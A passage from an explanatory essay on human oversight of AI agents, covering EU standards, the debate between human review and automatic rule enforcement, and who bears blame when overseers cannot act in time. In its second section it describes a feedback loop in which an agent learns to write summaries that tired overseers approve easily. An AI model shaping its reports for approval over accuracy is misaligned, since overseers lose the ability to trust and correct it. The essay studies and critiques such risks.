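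A technical standard could require providers to state how fast an overseer must respond and to test whether people can respond that fast. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports that in early 2026 the standard covering human oversight was still a working draft, and that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

### The dispute over nominal oversight

Researchers disagree about how much of this work people should do while an agent is running. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to design agents around the needs of their overseers. Like Bainbridge, they argue that overseeing a machine weakens the skills needed to oversee it. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, developers train the agent on those approvals, and the agent learns to write summaries that are easy to approve.

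One paper's proposed remedies include having the overseer write down her own decision before she sees the agent's recommendation, take regular breaks, and practice doing the work without AI. It also suggests planting known errors in the agent's output to test whether she catches them. It acknowledges that users may dislike systems that make them think harder, and that measuring overseers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance. The measures come from earlier research, and the paper does not test them together on agents.

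Others would rely more on automatic enforcement. In Peng's design, people write the rules and software applies them at the moment of each action, involving a person only when a rule requires it. Peng considers prompts and human review valuable but points out that they don't guarantee a forbidden payment will fail. Partnership on AI favours automatic monitors that halt the agent or alert a person, though it warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent and badly tuned monitors may overwhelm people with alerts.

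The two sides overlap more than this suggests. Mitchell and colleagues include automatic checks and limits on what an agent may do without approval, and Peng's system keeps approvals valid while a person thinks. The two sides differ mainly on whether people can express enough of their judgement in advance. People can do this for a budget, but for a research task like the one with the fruit flies, the rule would have been hard to write before anyone had seen the mistake.

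Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) reports the legal scholar Melanie Fink's argument that civil servants may be formally accountable for decisions made with AI while lacking the time or understanding to influence them. She calls this setting the human up for failure. Overseers in that position may take the blame for harm they couldn't have prevented, while the people who designed their jobs escape it. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn that giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm creates an illusion of control.

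*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four things an effective overseer needs: the power to change what happens, access to the relevant facts, control over her own actions and suitable intentions. The first three are enough to make her morally responsible. An overseer whose stop button always works too late lacks the power to change what happens, even if she watches carefully.

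The operator in the Tempe crash might have prevented the death if she had been watching the road, but Uber had given her a task that people do badly, without a second crew member or a timely alarm. Blaming only her would have left those faults in place.

An employer can test beforehand whether an overseer has a fair chance of stopping errors in time. Planting errors, as Mitchell and colleagues propose, would show how many she catches. Timing her responses as well would show how many she would have stopped before they did harm. If a rested, trained person usually fails the test, the employer should change the arrangement before holding her responsible for the results. Fink would also give people different work because, in Fink's view, they are poor at double-checking an algorithm's accuracy but can listen to the people a decision affects. Listening doesn't require them to keep pace with a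 machine.
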